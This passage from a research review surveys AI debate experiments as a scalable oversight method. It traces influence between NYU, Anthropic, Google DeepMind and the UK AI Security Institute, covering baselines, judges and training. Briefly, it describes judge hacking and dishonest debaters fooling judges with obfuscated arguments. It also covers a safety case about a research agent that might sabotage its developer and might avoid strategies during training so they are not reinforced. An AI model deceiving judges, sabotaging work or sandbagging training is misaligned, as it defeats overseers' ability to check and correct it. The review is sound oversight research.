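The baseline's effect has the strongest support, because Arnesen and colleagues changed little besides what the judge read. There is also controlled evidence that training a debater helps on hidden stories, and that extra rounds usually add little for model debaters. The evidence on training pressure is nearly as direct, although Google DeepMind also used a lower learning rate for debate. The evidence is weaker for hidden information, because the tasks also differed, and for judge type, because the judges' prior knowledge also differed.

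Two popular explanations rest entirely on comparing dissimilar studies. One is that longer debates explain why NYU's results differed between 2022 and 2023. The other is that harder problems explain why judge hacking grew in the MATS project and fell at Google DeepMind. Word limits could also explain the difference in judge hacking, and this explanation has some support within a single study. In Google DeepMind's early runs without word limits, the critic soon dominated the debates.

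Reviews haven't resolved these questions, and they sometimes describe the same work differently. Kenton and colleagues call Anthropic's 2023 results promising, while Arnesen and colleagues cite them as a failure to raise judges' accuracy significantly. Both descriptions are defensible, because training the judge helped but stronger debaters didn't clearly help. Elasky and colleagues decline to reconcile Khan's findings with Google DeepMind's, saying that the protocols, tasks and judges all differ. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) that the field lacks a systematic way to compare oversight methods and that existing debate experiments don't generalise to other protocols.

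Google DeepMind's 2024 study comes closest to varying these factors together. It combined nine tasks with several judges and protocols, but it varied the number of rounds and the selection of speeches separately, had no human judges, and did not train any models. Arcadia varied the number of rounds and the pressure on each player together, but its main analysis used only 28 questions.

Testing how two factors interact takes far more data than testing one. Suppose hiding the text changes debate's advantage over consultancy by 10 points. If judges are right about 70% of the time, an experiment would need roughly 660 independent judgements in each of four conditions, or more than 2,600 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. NYU's 2023 comparison of human debate with human consultancy had 250 sessions. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements over their whole project,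 so this scale is achievable, but a new experiment would need many more questions than the 47 in their main test.

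## What passed between laboratories and universities

Debate researchers have borrowed questions, baselines and prompts from one another, and several have worked at more than one of the institutions involved. It is harder to show that one group's findings changed another group's plans. The best evidence is a statement by researchers that an earlier result shaped their design. Shared authors or materials show that groups were in contact, but not what they learned, and if the only evidence is that one study came after another, any claim of influence is a guess.

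### Overlapping teams

Samuel Bowman links more of the early experiments than anyone else. Bowman co-wrote the QuALITY dataset, NYU's three debate papers of 2022 and 2023, Anthropic's 2022 trial of people with a chat assistant, and the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues. Michael and colleagues list Bowman at both NYU and Anthropic in 2023, while Khan and colleagues list only Anthropic. Ethan Perez co-wrote NYU's single-turn study, the Anthropic trial and the study by Khan and colleagues, who list Perez at Anthropic and FAR AI, a research organisation.

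Khan's study had ten authors, four at University College London, four at Anthropic and two at MATS, the mentoring programme. Khan, at University College London, led the work, and Dan Valentine of MATS ran the human trials. Bowman and Perez were among the advisers.

The papers' acknowledgements show further contact. Khan, Valentine and John Hughes, who led the infrastructure for Khan's study, commented on a draft of NYU's 2023 paper. So did Irving, Christiano and Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debates. Khan's team later thanked two of the NYU authors for technical advice, and in 2024 Google DeepMind's team thanked members of both groups.

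The NYU and Khan studies used the same dataset and shared an author, so their results are not fully independent confirmations that debate beats consultancy. Google DeepMind's 2024 comparison had 11 authors, none of whom had worked on either study. Its agreement with the other two studies on hidden-text tasks is therefore stronger evidence, although it reused much of Khan's setup.

Irving worked on both OpenAI's debate proposal and later debate theory. According to Resolution, a nonprofit Irving co-founded in 2026, Irving's former employers include OpenAI and DeepMind, followed by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Irving did not co-write either of Google DeepMind's papers on debate experiments. Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind co-wrote both and has also worked with Irving on debate theory, including prover-estimator debate.

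Their latest joint paper turns an idea from OpenAI's human debates into a theorem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate a judge needs to read. The team came from Google DeepMind, AISI, the University of Haifa and Rutgers University. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out every step of a computation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. If the computation is a circuit with *m* logic gates, the judge has to read at most

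log₂(*m*) + 3

bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge then reads that gate's output and its two inputs, which makes 23 bits in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination, the name that OpenAI's team gave to its remedy for ambiguous claims. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Alice still has to write out a million values.

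Jacob Pfau's affiliations are weaker evidence of influence. He has been at both AISI and NYU, and mentored the Arcadia and MATS projects of 2026, but he did not co-write any of NYU's papers on its debate experiments, so his affiliation with both doesn't show that NYU's debate group shaped AISI's work.

### Questions, baselines and prompts

Use of QuALITY spread from NYU to Anthropic, University College London and Google DeepMind. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues said they included it partly for comparison with existing work, and they used the same 400 questions as one of Khan's main tests. They also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Five of GPQA's eight authors had also co-written NYU's 2023 debate paper.

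Consultancy is the clearest case of one group adopting another's method. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* credits the baseline to NYU and names four later studies that used it. Many other baselines were possible, so it is unlikely that researchers all arrived independently at a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues thought consultancy was probably too easy to beat, which is its main weakness, but they kept it and added open consultancy, taken from Roger's online post.

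Google DeepMind's team also based its prompts on Khan's, with small changes. For example, it asked debaters for a "passage" instead of a "quote", because models asked for quotes tended to look only for lines of dialogue. The method of checking quotations came from Anthropic's 2023 project through Khan's study.

Some differences between Khan's study and Kenton's at Google DeepMind are easy to miss. Khan's Elo formula divides the gap between two ratings by 400, and Kenton's divides it by 500, so a 200-point lead means an expected win rate of 76% in Khan's study but 72% in Kenton's. The teams also chose persuasive arguments differently. Khan's preference model scored each argument against a placeholder, using the model's internal probabilities. Kenton's team didn't have those probabilities for their debater, so they asked it to compare its own drafts.

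NYU and Khan's team both released their code. In 2024, NYU used both teams' transcripts to train a small Llama model to debate.

### How earlier results shaped later designs

| Earlier work | Later work | What the later work took up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chat-assistant trial, 2022 | NYU, 2023 | Testing oversight on questions with known answers | Stated; shared author |
| NYU, 2022 | NYU, 2023 | Longer debates, a hidden story and questions from the judge | Differences stated; shared authors |
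| NYU, 2023 | University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024 | The hidden story and consultancy | Stated; shared author |
| University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024 | NYU, 2024 | A judge that consultants can't fool so easily | Stated |
| University College London, Anthropic and partners, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Tasks with nothing hidden; no questions from the judge in debates | Stated |
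| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Training the debaters | Stated as a plan; shared authors |
| AISI, 2025 | University of Buenos Aires and partners, 2026 | Panels of judges | Stated |
| AISI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2026 | Debate as a training method | Mostly dates |

Michael and colleagues list how their design differs from NYU's 2022 experiments and suggest that these differences explain their better result. But they credit several of the main choices, including letting the judge ask questions, to their own pilot debates, so they may have learned as much from those pilots as from the earlier papers.

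In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael presents NYU's retrained 2024 judge as a response to how easily consultants had fooled Khan's model judge.

Google DeepMind's 2024 study is the most direct example of one group's finding changing another's design. Kenton and colleagues did not let judges ask questions during debates, because Khan's team had found that questions didn't help. This saved effort, but Khan's main result came from debates about stories that the judge couldn't see. Questions might help more when a judge is trying to follow a mathematical argument, but the 2024 study can't show whether they do.

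Kenton and colleagues did check another of Khan's recommendations, that model judges should read each debate twice with the answers in both orders, which doubles the computation needed for judging. They found no significant effect on average accuracy and concluded that randomising the order was enough.

Kenton and colleagues named training as their most immediate next step in 2024, so they didn't need AISI's 2025 work on debate training to suggest Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment. Brown-Cohen's work with Irving still makes some influence from AISI plausible.

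Disappointing results seem to have changed researchers' plans more than their overall view of debate. Michael called Google DeepMind's 2024 results "a little bit disappointing" but argued for investing much more in debate. AISI's researchers cited the same results as a limit on the evidence but still proposed a safety argument based on debate. This may partly be a selection effect, because researchers who gave up on debate would be less likely to publish more about it.

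### The UK AI Security Institute since 2025

AISI's main contribution has been to set out what evidence a developer would need before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outlined one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument makes four claims:

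1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low after deployment.
4. The agent can't cause a disaster with so few errors.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet. They have no reliable way to tell whether a model is avoiding successful strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced. They also left blank the evidence for stability, the condition that prover-estimator debate depends on.

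The experiments with human judges are mainly relevant to the second claim. In the sketch, a model imitates human judges, so both the judges and the imitation have to be reliable. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly about systematic errors and propose looking for them with trial debates, starting with subjects such as mathematics, where researchers can check the verdicts. They admit that this might not carry over to questions without checkable answers, and that nobody knows how much bias is acceptable.

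The sketch cites the NYU and Khan studies as evidence that debate helps when debaters have more information than the judge, but says this hasn't carried over to settings where they have little or no such advantage. The experiments helped to identify problems, but the sketch's central evidence is theory about training rather than test results. It describes itself as the first of its kind to take this approach.

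UK AISI has asked outside researchers to work on many of these problems. In *Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions inspired partly by Irving and Askell's 2019 paper, it asks whether pooling judges, weighting their verdicts by confidence or letting them discuss a case reduces errors. It also notes that NYU's 2023 experiment didn't use cross-examination, and asks for human trials of both cross-examination and prover-estimator debate. In a separate request, it asks for a set of questions on which a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, so that researchers can study the problem more systematically than OpenAI's team could.

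At least one group has taken up part of this agenda. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites AISI among those who had suggested using several judges, and tested voting, confidence weighting and discussion. The citation is better evidence of influence than the dates alone, though the paper also cites theoretical work on juries and long-standing research on group judgment.

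UK AISI also provides money. Its *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) introduced a fund of over £15 million, which Resolution later put at £30 million. According to the UK government, researchers could receive grants of up to £1 million, as well as cloud computing for experiments that universities can't usually afford. The fund covers alignment research in general, so its size is a poor guide to spending on debate.

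The clearest case of AISI paying for debate experiments is its funding of the group at Arcadia. The MATS training project is more loosely connected to AISI, through Pfau's mentoring. Both projects used model judges, so neither provides the human trials of cross-examination and prover-estimator debate that AISI requested.

Some of this work may now move outside government. The founding team of Resolution, a nonprofit, includes Irving and other researchers from AISI's alignment team. Irving was its chief scientist by June 2026, when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that it wants to put outside alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading AI companies. Of the $160 million, $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant could pay for large training experiments, but it covers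 a broad research programme and doesn't commit Resolution to running any on debate.

### Who runs which experiments

Universities have run or led most of the human-judge debate studies since 2022. NYU ran three, and a group centred on the University of Buenos Aires led another. Researchers at University College London led Khan's study, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, led the COVID-19 study, and a team at Brown University ran the detective-story debates. OpenAI had run the first human debates. Google DeepMind used no human judges in either of its studies. Kenton and colleagues listed the lack of human judges as a limitation in 2024 and suggested a human study as future work.

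Several university studies depended on AI companies. OpenAI gave the NYU group credits and access to a version of GPT-4 that could read long texts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Khan's team access to models, and Anthropic also provided some of the team's funding. AI companies also built the models that argued in several of these studies.

The division is less clear for training. Anthropic and Google DeepMind trained debaters, but so did NYU and the MATS researchers, using smaller open models. The companies have trained the most capable debaters, though, and Kenton and colleagues point out that their 2026 study used stronger models and harder problems, and updated all of the model's parameters.

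Cost probably explains much of this. Michael expected debate to need as much investment as companies already put into RLHF, including a lot of human feedback, and thought well-resourced organisations were best placed to provide it. Human studies are also slow, and the NYU group needed almost a year to get from its first pilots to final results.

Outsiders can't repeat Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment exactly:

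| Part of the experiment | Available to outsiders? |
|---|---|
| Judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Yes |
| Instructions for the critic | Yes |
| Starting version of the trained model | No |
| Mathematics problems | No |
| Training algorithm | No |

Outside researchers can test the same idea with an open model and public problems, as the MATS researchers did. But they can't swap in Google DeepMind's data or algorithm, which makes it harder to explain why judge hacking grew in the MATS study and fell at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind could help without releasing its model by running its own method on the public problems the MATS researchers used.

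Older experiments can also be hard to repeat. Khan's code is public, but the debaters were commercial models, so nobody can use it to reproduce the results once a company withdraws those models. NYU's human debaters are just as hard to replace, since they had practised together for months. Experiments that use open models are easier to repeat. Kenton and colleagues included the open model Gemma 7B in 2024 partly for this reason, though the debaters in their main experiments were Gemini 1.5 Pro, which isn't open.

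### Better models as a rival explanation

Some of these changes might have happened even if the groups had never read one another's work. OpenAI used human debaters because language models couldn't yet argue well. In 2023, NYU's team still used people to stand in for future AI systems and found GPT-4 a poor substitute for them. By 2024, Khan's team could use models throughout, which let them control the debaters' skill and have copies of the same model debate each other.

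The move to training has a similar explanation. Irving and colleagues proposed self-play in 2018, and both NYU and Google DeepMind later named training as future work. Both already had the idea but needed models good enough to learn from training. In 2026 the MATS and Google DeepMind teams produced similar training designs at about the same time, and Kenton and colleagues describe the MATS study as concurrent work. The designs probably resemble each other more because of the 2018 proposal and better models than because either group copied the other.

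Model progress does not explain other changes well. People were the debaters and judges in NYU's main comparisons in both 2022 and 2023, so better language models can't explain why the group hid the story or lengthened the debates. Khan's study and Google DeepMind's first comparison came out five months apart and used models of roughly similar ability, but Khan's concentrated on hidden stories and DeepMind's on a wide range of tasks. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind said they made this choice because hiding the text limited the judge artificially.

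Improvements in models largely determined when researchers could replace human debaters and begin training, but earlier studies had more influence on which questions they used and what they compared debate with. Several groups chose the same 50–50 consultancy baseline, and Google DeepMind reused Khan's questions and prompts. Improvements in models can't explain these choices either.
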